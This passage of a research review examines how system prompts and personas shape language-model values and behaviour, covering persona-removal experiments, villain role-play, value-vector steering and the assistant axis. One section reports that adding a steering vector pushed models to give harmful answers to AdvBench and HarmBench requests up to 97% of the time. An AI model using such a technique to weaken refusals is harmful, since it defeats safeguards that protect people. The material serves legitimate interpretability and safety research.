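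In a second experiment, on a model with a weak default, a system prompt raised the model's score about as much as further training did. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 8B was the least "loving" of four small models, scoring 1426 on a scale where 1500 is average. With a system prompt describing a loving character, it scored 1579, and a copy trained on the same description scored 1573.

Researchers can't tell from any of these scores whether a persona changed a particular choice, because that requires knowing what the model would have done in the same situation without the persona.

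### Removing the persona just before a choice

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, made this comparison inside stories. They used 20 English short stories from 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, after checking that the models could not recall the texts. They stopped each story between 56% and 70% of the way through. A language model turned the text before that point into a simulated world, with a persona card for each main character. The cards covered traits, values, relationships, private knowledge and goals.

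One model then played all the main characters as the story continued. Other models ran the world and played the minor characters, but none directed the plot. The team did this with each of six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7 Plus.

A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, picked out the choices that had consequences and described them on a five-step scale:

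- Yield means giving way or dropping a plan.
- Hold means waiting, or avoiding the decision.
- Press means pursuing a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating.
- Oppose means openly refusing, accusing or making demands.
- Cross means crossing a line through force, threats, theft, deception or breaking a rule.

Each choice received three labels. For the first, the judge read the persona card and the situation, without seeing the character's action, and decided what the persona called for. It could add one neighbouring step if the card clearly supported that too. The second label recorded what the character did. The third recorded what the model did when the team reran the same moment with the card replaced by "You are a character in this story".

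From these labels they calculated two measures:

adherence = share of choices in which the character's action fits the persona

efficacy = share of choices in which the action fits the persona and has a different label from the action without the persona

In one story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job at Lady Isolde's manor and want to be paid and leave. Isolde orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's card says he puts solidarity before comfort, so the judge decided his persona called for "oppose". GPT-5.5, playing Caspar, refused to leave Nell. Without the card, it had him walk towards the foyer as ordered while looking for a way out, which the judge labelled "press".

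This choice counts towards both adherence and efficacy. If Caspar had also refused without the card, his refusal would have counted only towards adherence. If he had walked to the foyer even with the card, his choice would have counted towards neither, and the default would have overridden the persona.

### Most choices fit the persona anyway

The judge labelled 3,846 choices. During the stories, the team interviewed the characters to check that their knowledge, relationships and traits still matched their cards. The main results cover the 2,824 choices made by characters who passed these checks.

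| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Default already fitted the persona | Persona prevailed when the default didn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 17% | 74% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 16% | 73% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 7% | 81% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86% | 18% | 74% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 16% | 72% | 54% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 84% | 16% | 74% | 60% |

Adherence of 80% or more overstates the personas' effect, because on about three choices in four the model did something that fitted the persona even without the persona card. The persona visibly changed the outcome on fewer than one choice in five, and on only 7% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

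A character could do well in the interviews without its persona affecting its choices. In Claude Sonnet 5's version of the manor story, Isolde's card put her supremacy above any moral restraint, and her interview answers scored 100 out of 100 on her traits every time. Yet when her persona called for force, she backed off, just as the model did without the card. Across all the characters, correlations between interview trait scores and efficacy ranged from −0.22 to 0.09. However, most interview scores were close to the maximum, so there was little variation from which to detect a correlation.

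### Is the default more cautious than the characters?

Without the persona, the model chose a weaker, more cautious action than the persona called for on about one choice in six, and a stronger one on about one in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go.

The results for each kind of call, pooled across the six models, give a more complicated picture.

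| What the persona called for | Share of choices | Character did it | Model did it without the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 66% |

Characters followed a call to cross a line four times in five, and under five of the models the rate was between 79% and 87%. They followed calls to yield less often, whereas a ceiling would have produced the opposite pattern. "Cross" is the top of the scale and "yield" is the bottom, so any departure from either is towards the middle. The models seem to have pulled characters in from both ends.

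The study's figures also imply that characters with their cards acted more forcefully than the card called for on about 10% of choices, and less forcefully on about 7%. The default may look cautious partly because the personas called for opposing or crossing three times as often as for yielding or holding. A model that was given no information about the character and tended to choose "press" would be too mild more often than too forceful.

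GPT-5.5 provides better evidence of a ceiling, since its characters kept only 64% of the calls to cross a line. Adherence was also somewhat lower on high-risk choices (77% to 83%, depending on the model) than on low-risk ones (80% to 96%). But because "cross" covers everything from hiding an important fact to violence, the label can't show whether a model readily lets a character lie but holds back from having one stab somebody.

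The stories' endings seem to support caution more strongly. In the authors' versions, 39 of 40 stories resolved their central tension. Only 7 of the 240 simulated versions ended with a character achieving a goal, and many ended with everyone waiting. In one script, a secretary accepts a deal that will save her cousin, but in all six models' simulations she neither accepted nor refused it.

When GPT-5.5 played all 40 stories without any personas, no character achieved a goal, so the personas can't be the cause of the standstills. But the instructions given to every model allowed "Caution, hesitation, refusal, waiting, or de-escalation" if they suited the character, and ruled out adding drama for its own sake. The program also ended a story after two rounds without material change, and nothing in the simulation worked towards an ending the way an author normally does. The standstills may owe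 as much to this design as to the models' defaults. Running the same stories with an instruction that favours decisive action would help separate the two explanations.

### What remains when the card is gone

The comparison works only if removing the card removes the persona, and it probably doesn't remove it completely. The model still had the character's name, location, factual memories and the story so far. By the time Caspar reached the corridor, GPT-5.5 had been playing him from his card for twelve rounds, so the transcript contained many examples of his manner and loyalties. Fraile Navarro's tests of the assistant Paul, described in the previous section, showed that a conversation history can keep a model in character for a while after the persona is removed.

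Facts and traits are also hard to separate. The memories on one character's card include "I want to understand Yola and the source of the magic more than anything", which is a motive. If entries like this stay in the prompt, the model still has information about what the character wants. Even in the GPT-5.5 stories that never used the cards, the median interview score for traits was 90 out of 100 when the judge compared the answers with the missing cards. The model could evidently infer a good deal about the character from the situation alone.

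For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues treat efficacy as a lower bound on how often the persona mattered. They show that, under certain assumptions, the true share lies between efficacy and adherence, which for GPT-5.5 is between 17% and 86%. The "fewer than one in five" figure therefore includes only the changes that the test could detect, and the persona may have influenced many more choices.

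Chance could push the result the other way. A model can act differently on two attempts at the same moment with the same prompt, and the team ran each version only once, so some of the apparent effects of the persona may be due to chance. Repeating each choice with the card still in place would show how many are.

A judge model assigned the labels. To check it, three of the study's authors independently labelled a sample of 300 choices. The judge's agreement with their majority label, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for what the persona called for, 0.71 for what the character did and 0.66 for what the model did without the card. The annotators agreed with one another less than that (0.51, 0.51 and 0.43), so the judge did as well as a person would. But people often disagree about what a persona calls for, and adherence and efficacy both depend on that label. On a subset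 of the sample, efficacy was 18% using the human labels and 25% using the judge's, so the judge may have counted persona effects that people would not.

A more basic limitation for questions about values is that the scale measures only how hard a character pushes. An honest merchant who discloses a defect and a greedy one who asks for more money can both "press" in a negotiation. If a persona changed the first kind of action into the second, the efficacy score would not reflect the change. The results therefore show that the default strongly influences how forceful characters are, but they don't show how much it affects which values those characters serve.

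### Playing villains

If the default survives under a persona, it should be easiest to see in characters whose values conflict with the model's training. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels:

| Level | Example or description | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
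| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning people who may use questionable methods | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | People who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, o3, Grok 4 and GLM-4.6. Each prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene. Language models acting as raters then listed the ways in which the performance contradicted the profile, and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The fidelity score is

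fidelity = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of severities) − 0.1 × (highest severity) + 0.15 × (number of turns)

where the last term makes up for the extra chances to slip in a longer dialogue.

The fall from heroes to villains was consistent across models but small, at 0.59 points in total. By the formula, one more minor slip per character would lower the score by about that much, if the dialogues are equally long. Nearly three quarters of the fall came between the second and third levels, so the difficulty began with selfish characters and increased only slightly with malicious ones.

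Hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the highest average penalties among the villains' traits (3.55, 3.54 and 3.52). Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. They also point out that the Claude models, which they regard as strongly safety-trained, ranked much lower at playing villains than in a general comparison of chatbots. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th out of 18 in the villain ranking, and GLM-4.6 came first.

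### Safety training or lack of skill?

Several of the study's results don't fit that explanation well. Safety training would hardly discourage loyalty, yet loyal heroes drew an average penalty of 3.43, slightly more than malicious villains did (3.42). Loyal villains drew 3.74, more than hypocritical villains did, although there were only 23 loyal villains. Without step-by-step reasoning, Grok 4 Fast's score fell by 0.72 points from heroes to villains, nearly as much as Claude Opus 4.1's (0.75), so the Claude model's low rank doesn't reflect an unusually large drop.

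In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve is supposed to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. If training had held the model back from bad behaviour in general, it would more likely have made both characters too nice. The best-played villains included Francis Begbie, the violent thug in *Trainspotting*. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deception more than aggression, but they didn't test this, and subtle manipulation may simply be harder to write than rage.

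*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Five open models, including Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2, played 211 characters with profiles of similar length and detail. It made little difference whether the character came from a well-known work or whether the profile was a list or a narrative. But in group scenes, average scores were 6 to 9 points lower when most characters were immoral.

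The team then rewrote existing character profiles to reverse their morality. Qwen3 235B's score in these scenes fell by 22 points when it played moral characters rewritten as immoral, but rose by only 3.5 when it played immoral characters rewritten as moral. Rewriting itself may have lowered both results, for instance by making the profiles less coherent. If it lowered them equally, immorality lowered the score by about 13 points and rewriting by about 9. The handicap therefore depends on the character's values and can't be explained by which characters the models know.

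To see where the handicap comes from, Jun and colleagues compared two stages of post-training. A model first learns from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers in a stage called direct preference optimisation.

| | Moral characters | Immoral characters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to character, after the first stage | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.4 |
| Fidelity to character, after the second stage | 16.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
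| Average of all ratings, after the first stage | 19.7 | 15.4 | 4.3 |
| Average of all ratings, after the second stage | 25.4 | 17.8 | 7.6 |

After the second stage of training, the model's fidelity to immoral characters fell by about half, while its fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. Lack of skill can't explain the drop, because the model had played immoral characters better before that stage. But the average rating already showed a gap between moral and immoral characters after the first stage, and the team did not isolate the safety-related examples from the rest of the preference data. The result is therefore good evidence that post-training widens the gap, but weaker evidence that safety training is the cause.

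The same team also narrowed the gap without retraining the model, by changing how it picks tokens to give the character's disposition more influence. This suggests that models retain at least some ability to play immoral characters, and that their usual way of generating text suppresses it.

Models also favour the ethical side when they only have to choose an action, which takes no literary skill. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models a role and nearly 24,000 dilemmas between a value attributed to the role and an ethical one. The share of decisions favouring the role's value ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1 and barely changed with the difficulty of the dilemma. The coding agents that abandoned their prompted rules showed a similar preference for privacy and security.

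These figures probably exaggerate how often the models abandoned their roles. GPT-4o wrote the role's values to oppose the ethical ones, whether or not the role suggested such a conflict. One role was a trade compliance officer who has to decide whether to report a minor violation, which would delay an urgent shipment. Reporting it counted as taking the "ethical" side, but it is also the officer's job.

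In ANIMASK, by contrast, characters usually crossed a line when their personas called for it, but the two kinds of study measure different things. If Maeve abandons her scheme and threatens to kill Erawan, ANIMASK would count her as doing what her persona called for, because she has crossed a line. A rater of character fidelity would deduct points, because Maeve is supposed to be cunning. A model can make the choice a persona requires and still carry it out in a way the character never would.

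## What happens inside a model when values are prompted?

Researchers can't always tell from behaviour alone what a prompt contributed to a model's choice. They can also examine the numbers the model computes as it reads a value prompt and writes its answer, if its developers have published the weights.

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, each layer passes on 3,584 activations per token.

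A direction is a pattern of change in a model's activations. Suppose a tiny model has only two activations, which average (5, 2) when its answers express kindness and (3, 3) when they don't. The difference is the direction (2, −1), which means the first activation rises by two and the second falls by one. Researchers can add (2, −1) to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering. If the answers become kinder, the direction influences kindness and isn't just correlated with it.

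### Value vectors with and without a prompt

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared how models express values by default and on request. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all small open models. For each of the ten Schwartz values, they followed these steps:

1. The model answered 26,334 opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots.
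2. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that didn't.
3. The team averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other.

The result is a value vector:

v = mean activations (value expressed) − mean activations (value not expressed)

They did this once with no system prompt, which gave an "intrinsic" vector, and once with value prompts such as "You value Stimulation" followed by a definition, which gave a "prompted" vector.

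Each vector contains everything that differs between the two groups of answers, not just the value. In the paper's example for achievement, advice on getting a higher salary expresses the value, while advice on separating self-worth from productivity doesn't. Without a value prompt, the user's question largely determines an answer's group, so the intrinsic vector probably includes typical topics, such as work. With a value prompt, the answers that express the value are also the ones that followed the instruction, so the prompted vector probably includes following instructions.

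### Separating what the vectors share

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value had a positive cosine at every layer. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a modest positive cosine is unlikely to be due to chance.

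Han and colleagues separated this overlap from the rest in two ways. One was to subtract from each vector its projection on the other, which is the part that points along it. For a prompted vector p and an intrinsic vector i,

p without i = p − (p · i / i · i) i

where p · i means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.5, this subtracts half of i from p. What remains is at right angles to i and has a length of 0.87.

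The other method finds a shared axis, which captures as much of both vectors as possible, and a contrast axis at right angles to it. For example, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, and the shared axis runs halfway between them. Both vectors have a coordinate of 0.87 on the shared axis, while on the contrast axis one has +0.5 and the other −0.5. Squaring these coordinates shows that 75% of the vectors' energy, or squared length, lies on the shared axis and 25% on the contrast axis. For any two vectors of length 1 with a positive cosine c, the shares are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2.

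The coordinates are +0.5 and −0.5, so the "unique" intrinsic and prompted axes also lie on the same line and point in opposite directions. This would be true of any two vectors with a positive cosine, whatever they represented. The leftovers from the projection method also point partly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.5 in this example. If the intrinsic side makes a model's wording more varied and the prompted side makes it less varied, the two results may therefore be a single difference measured in opposite directions.

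The shared axes seem to carry the meaning of the values. When the team plotted the ten shared axes of Qwen2.5 7B in two dimensions, the axes formed clusters that roughly matched the Schwartz circle, while the contrast axes didn't reproduce it.

### What happens when researchers add the vectors?

To test the vectors' influence, the team added each one to the model's activations while it answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They used the greatest strength that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than 5 points. The table shows how much adding a vector raised the score for its value in Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the ten values and five languages. The model either chose a rating or wrote a free answer, which GPT-4o scored.

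| Vector added | Chosen ratings (1 to 6) | Written answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

When the model chose ratings, the prompted vector had a larger effect than the intrinsic vector. With the overlap between them removed, the prompted vector kept almost three quarters of its effect, while the intrinsic vector kept only about a quarter. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting adds something distinct. But in written answers, the two vectors had nearly equal effects, and each kept about half without the overlap. The prompted vector's advantage may therefore have more to do with how the model picks a rating than with the value. For example, a vector that made the model agree with every item would also raise the score for the value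 under test.

The advantage also depended on steering strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, the prompted vector raised English ratings more than the intrinsic vector did at moderate strength (+1.73 versus +1.22), but less at twice that strength (+1.02 versus +1.54).

The team then steered the models on 2,973 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer expressed the value more strongly. Both vectors made the answers express the value more strongly, and the prompted vector had a slightly larger effect. As in the earlier study of stakeholders in value conflicts, this measure can't show whether the models' recommendations changed.

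A better test of actions was MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records how often a player seeks power or breaks ethical rules. In Qwen2.5 7B, the intrinsic vector for power increased power-seeking by 7% relative to the unsteered model, and the prompted vector increased it by 11%. Both vectors for benevolence reduced it by about 3%. These effects were modest, but they show that a vector extracted from chat answers can affect choices in a very different task.

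### Varied wording and compliance

Steering with the unique intrinsic part of the vectors produced more varied wording than steering with the unique prompted part. Han and colleagues measured variety as the share of distinct two-word sequences in the steered answers to the dilemmas, which was 0.40 for the intrinsic part and 0.20 for the prompted part. When steered towards achievement with the prompted part, the model kept repeating words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal". With the intrinsic part, its frequent words included "provide", "consider" and "term", which have little to do with achievement. Since the intrinsic part also had a weak effect on the ratings, some of the variety may just reflect how the model writes when steering has little effect.

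Naming the value in the prompt also caused much of the repetition. When the team described achievement through behaviour instead ("You tend to seek out difficult tasks"), the distinct share under prompted steering rose from 0.28 to 0.35, the same as under intrinsic steering. The paper calls the recovery slight because intrinsic steering still produced more varied answers on its other measures. But the new prompts closed most of the gap even on the measure that adjusts for length.

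For each of ten values, the team subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions (average pairwise cosine 0.48), so prompting adds much the same thing whatever the value. The team then averaged them and added the result to models that had been given harmful requests and system prompts encouraging them to comply.

| Model and set of requests | Harmful answers, system prompt only | Harmful answers, vector added |
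|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 13% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 24% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 52% | 83% |

These requests were unrelated to the Schwartz values. The vector also helped models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation, where there is nothing to refuse, which suggests that it does more than weaken the model's tendency to refuse. It made almost no difference to strict formatting tasks that seemed beyond the models' abilities. Most likely, it makes a model more inclined to do what its prompt asks, within the limits of what it can do.

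The team built the prompted vector by comparing answers that followed a value prompt with answers that didn't, which makes this result less surprising. Still, the comparison could have produced a direction specific to each value, whereas part of the effect of "You value achievement" seems to be a general push to obey that a prompt to value kindness or tradition would produce equally well.

### The distance from the default assistant

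*The Assistant Axis* used persona prompts to map how characters differ inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The team gave each model five prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt. They discarded answers that didn't express the role and averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each role.

They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from figures such as bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end, only 3% of the range away from it. In the other main directions, it was much nearer the middle. The team then defined the axis more directly:

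assistant axis = mean activations as the default assistant − mean activations across the roles

A prompt to act as a reviewer thus leaves the model close to its default, while a prompt to act as a hermit moves it far from that default. Near the assistant end, models often take on a job but keep their usual identity. Qwen 3 32B, told to be an economist and asked where it came from, said that Alibaba had developed it. When the team steered it away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models often wrote in a mystical or theatrical style, whatever their role.

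Across many roles, the model tended to give harmful answers more often when the role was farther from the assistant end of the axis (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But a character's position on the axis doesn't show which values it has. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, yet the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Moving away from the default seems to make harmful characters possible, but not inevitable.

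The axis could also partly predate post-training. Steering the base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant end made them complete "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant. Post-training may have built the assistant from helpful characters the models had already learned from text.

### Which messages pull a model away?

The same team simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt for the models. The models drifted most from their default in conversations about therapy or philosophy. They drifted when users disclosed something painful, pressed them to describe their inner experience or asked for a distinctive literary voice. They stayed near their default when users asked technical or practical how-to questions or requested edits.

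The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. So the model seems to respond to each message rather than drift steadily over the conversation. In real conversations these two patterns may be hard to tell apart, because emotional messages tend to come in a row.

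Ordinary requests can also bring a model back from a persona. In one example, Qwen 3 32B was prompted to play a broker who arranges insider trading. Questions about the broker's background kept it in character, but requests for explanations moved it back towards the assistant. It had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but eventually refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. This could explain why the fictional characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study faded faster when users asked for recipes than when they interviewed the characters.

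The team also limited the movement by keeping the activations from falling below a set point on the axis. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to prompts with malicious personas by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. A model's position on the axis therefore influences its behaviour. None of the three models reasoned at length before answering, and language models played the users in the conversations, so reasoning systems with real users may behave differently.

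### Does the model believe its character?

A model playing Charles Darwin may assert that light travels through the aether, a substance physicists no longer believe in. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether such a role changes what the model internally treats as true. In the study, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B played ten historical figures and five general characters from past eras.

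They measured belief with a truth probe, a formula that combines the activations into one score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at the end of a statement. The team chose the weights w and the constant b using 800 true and 800 false statements, so that true ones would score high and false ones low. They then compared statements the character would have believed with statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false today. If the role made the model generally worse at telling truth from falsehood, it should affect both kinds equally.

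The system prompts changed what Llama said. It identified itself as the character in every answer to questions such as "What is your name?" But the probe scores changed little. For all 15 characters, falsehoods the character would have believed kept somewhat higher scores than those the character would have rejected, but even the higher scores didn't reach the range of true statements.

Some kinds of training had a larger effect. On a scale where 0 is the score of the average false statement and 1 that of the average true one, training Llama on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive method, which trained the model on a description of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself, raised it by 0.12. Training on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave in other areas too, raised the scores of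 statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. These results show that the probe can detect a larger change when there is one.

The team also had the models assert a false belief and then challenged them: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time after training on 300 answers and 62% after the more intensive character training, though the character training had moved its truth scores much less than the medical training had. Models with only a system prompt defended their character's beliefs least. They often backed down while staying in character, so a failure to stay in role doesn't explain the result.

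The probe might measure how plausible or familiar a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the trained models more often defended statements that the probe scored higher, which suggests that it measures something relevant. The study tested factual beliefs, which is a bigger limitation for applying it to prompted values. "Loyalty matters more than honesty" isn't true or false in the way that a claim about light is. A model playing Darwin could keep its knowledge of physics and still give real weight to Darwin's priorities in its choices.

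### One word in the dictator game

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B as it chose what share of its money to give away. They told the model "You are a generous decision maker" or "You are a selfish decision maker", and changed nothing else. It gave 49.1% as the generous character, 22.1% as the selfish one and 46.4% with no persona. The selfish persona therefore accounted for nine tenths of the difference between the two characters, because the model already gave close to half by default.

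To trace this difference, the team used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many simpler "features", only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction d, and the team scored it with

score = (activations for "generous" − activations for "selfish") · d

A score far from zero means the one-word change moves the activations strongly along that feature's direction. The researchers kept features whose scores had the same sign across nine versions of the prompts, then selected the 2,048 with the strongest scores, or 0.024% of the total. Most were in the model's middle layers. Of the features linked to strategy, about two thirds made words of self-interest such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, and the rest did the same for words of fairness such as "split" and "equal".

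The team then kept the generous prompt but set 328 features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. These features had been relatively more active in multi-step reasoning problems than in tests of sentiment and stereotypes. The model gave 10.3 points less, compared with 0.6 points less when the team did the same with 328 features chosen at random from a set they had left unclassified. The reverse swap increased giving under the selfish prompt. These features therefore help produce the 27-point difference in giving, but don't account for all of it.

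### Generosity or an equal split?

The team combined the features into a steering vector and added it to the model while it played other games without a persona. In the trust game, an investor gives another player money, hoping to get some back. The model invested 16% of its money by default, 43% when steered toward generosity and 3% when steered toward selfishness. So the internal difference that one word makes in the dictator game also affects other choices about sharing.

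But the vector may represent something narrower than generosity, namely a preference for equal shares. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Steering towards generosity made the model offer more, but also demand more before accepting an offer. A generous player has no obvious reason to demand more, unless they also want the shares to be equal. The vector also pushed the model towards an equal split in the dictator game.

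It could even be a general push towards larger numbers. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles, and the answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so the model had less room to give a larger number than when it chose how much money to give. A game in which the generous choice is a smaller number, such as how much to take from a shared pot, would be a better check.

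### Can activations show that a model holds a value?

Steering shows that changing a direction changes a model's choices, but not how much the model relies on that direction without intervention. Swapping features comes closer to showing this, because the replacement values are ones the model produces itself under another prompt.

Even a direction that the model uses may represent a value without indicating whether that value is the model's own or a character's. A novelist has to understand cruelty to write a convincing cruel king, and a model likewise needs some representation of a value to express it in character. The overlap between intrinsic and prompted vectors could therefore occur whether the model has adopted the requested value or is only portraying it.

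Schwartz defines a value as a goal that motivates action across situations. A harder test based on this definition would give a model a selfish persona and track its default direction for benevolence through a long task. If that direction stayed active, and removing it made the model more selfish, the trained default would still be affecting the model's choices under the persona. If the direction became inactive in every kind of situation, that would be stronger evidence that the prompt had replaced the default while the prompt remained in the text.

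## Are prompted values role-play?

Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to put loyalty above honesty, and the assistant then advises a user to cover for a friend. The assistant may be playing a loyal character while keeping the priorities it learned in training. It may have become a different character for that conversation. Or it may just be applying a rule, as a store clerk applies the returns policy without having any view about returns.

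The advice is the same in each case, so it can't show which description is right. But the descriptions lead to different predictions about what the assistant will do next, for instance if the user asks it to stop pretending.

### Three accounts and their predictions

According to what might be called the actor account, post-training has given the assistant values of its own, and a value prompt gives it a part to play. If this is right, the assistant should drop the prompted value when told to stop acting, and its trained values should show wherever the part gives no guidance or becomes hard to keep up.

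According to the character account, there is no actor underneath the characters a model produces. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text by all sorts of people, post-training makes one character (the helpful assistant) far more likely than the rest, and a prompt temporarily makes another character more likely. If so, prompted and trained values are the same kind of thing, though they differ in how firmly they are established. Enough pressure should dislodge trained values too, and a value should become gradually firmer as a prompt gets longer, includes more examples or is replaced by training.

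On the policy account, "put loyalty first" is an instruction like "answer in French", which the model follows without pretending or changing its priorities. The value should apply wherever the instruction does and last until someone with the authority to change the instruction does so. Similarly, if a customer tells an employee to "be yourself", the employee may admit to disliking a company policy but still has to apply it.

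Some internal evidence fits the policy account, since value prompts seem to add a similar push to comply whatever the value. A very literal version of the account does not easily explain the Value Anchor experiment, in which a prompt about obeying rules also raised the scores for neighbouring values. However, that prompt described a person, so inferring the person's other values was arguably part of following it.

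### Role-play without an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that role-play is the best way to understand a chatbot's behaviour. Despite the title, their view is closer to the character account than to the actor account. They write that "it is role-play all the way down" and that a base model has no authentic voice behind its roles.

In the simple chatbot the paper describes, hidden text at the start of a conversation introduces a character, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. Each further message adds to the description or overwrites part of it, so a user can lead the chatbot into a role its designers didn't intend. The paper compares this to improvised theatre, where the performer hasn't studied a part in advance.

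The game of twenty questions illustrates the difference. A chatbot told to think of an object answers each question consistently with its earlier answers, then names an object that fits them all. But if the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot could avoid this by writing an object down in hidden notes, which models trained to reason before answering can now do.

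Values may work in the same way. A prompt that puts loyalty first leaves open whether the loyal character also respects authority, and this may stay undetermined until a question comes up. An actor could fill such gaps from its own values. A researcher could test for this by asking the question many times at an ordinary temperature. Answers scattered over many different loyal characters would count against the actor account. Answers close to the trained default would be harder to interpret, because the default assistant is also the most likely character under the character account.

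The paper is about base models, and post-training might create something more like an actor, with stable priorities across roles. *The persona selection model* (Anthropic, 2026) extends the character account to finished assistants. It treats the language model as an actor or author who can simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant. It leaves open whether anything outside the assistant character also has goals. Anything that did would be an actor separate from the assistant.

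*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) offers some evidence about where the characters come from. It used a method that estimates which training texts contributed most to a given answer. For an answer in which an early AI assistant played a misaligned AI, the most influential texts for a model with 52 billion weights were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. So the model seems to have built the role from descriptions it had read. But an actor would need such material too, and the paper notes that many different mechanisms could produce role-play.

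### Kinds of role-play

The term "role-play" covers several different claims. In *Mask or Mind?*, a philosophy paper still in progress, Berger and Dung (2026) complain that researchers apply these views inconsistently and that it is unclear what each one predicts. Williams (2026) takes up two of their distinctions in *Do bots feel bad?* while asking whether language models have states that work like pleasure and pain.

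In one kind of role-play, called situational, a model sometimes pretends to be a character and at other times acts on mental states of its own, if it has any. A request to play pirates can start it, and so can a subtler hint about what the user expects. This corresponds to the actor account. In the other kind, called persona-selection, the model attributes beliefs and preferences to the assistant character and acts them out even when nobody has asked it to pretend. This corresponds to the character account.

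Williams suggests testing for situational role-play by comparing a model's internal activity when it plays a character on request and when it speaks as itself. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the same internal directions for emotions were active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both cases. Williams counts this as some evidence that the assistant's own displays of emotion are no more real than its acting. But the model also used those directions to represent the emotions of users and people in stories, so they may represent emotion in general, regardless of whose it is.

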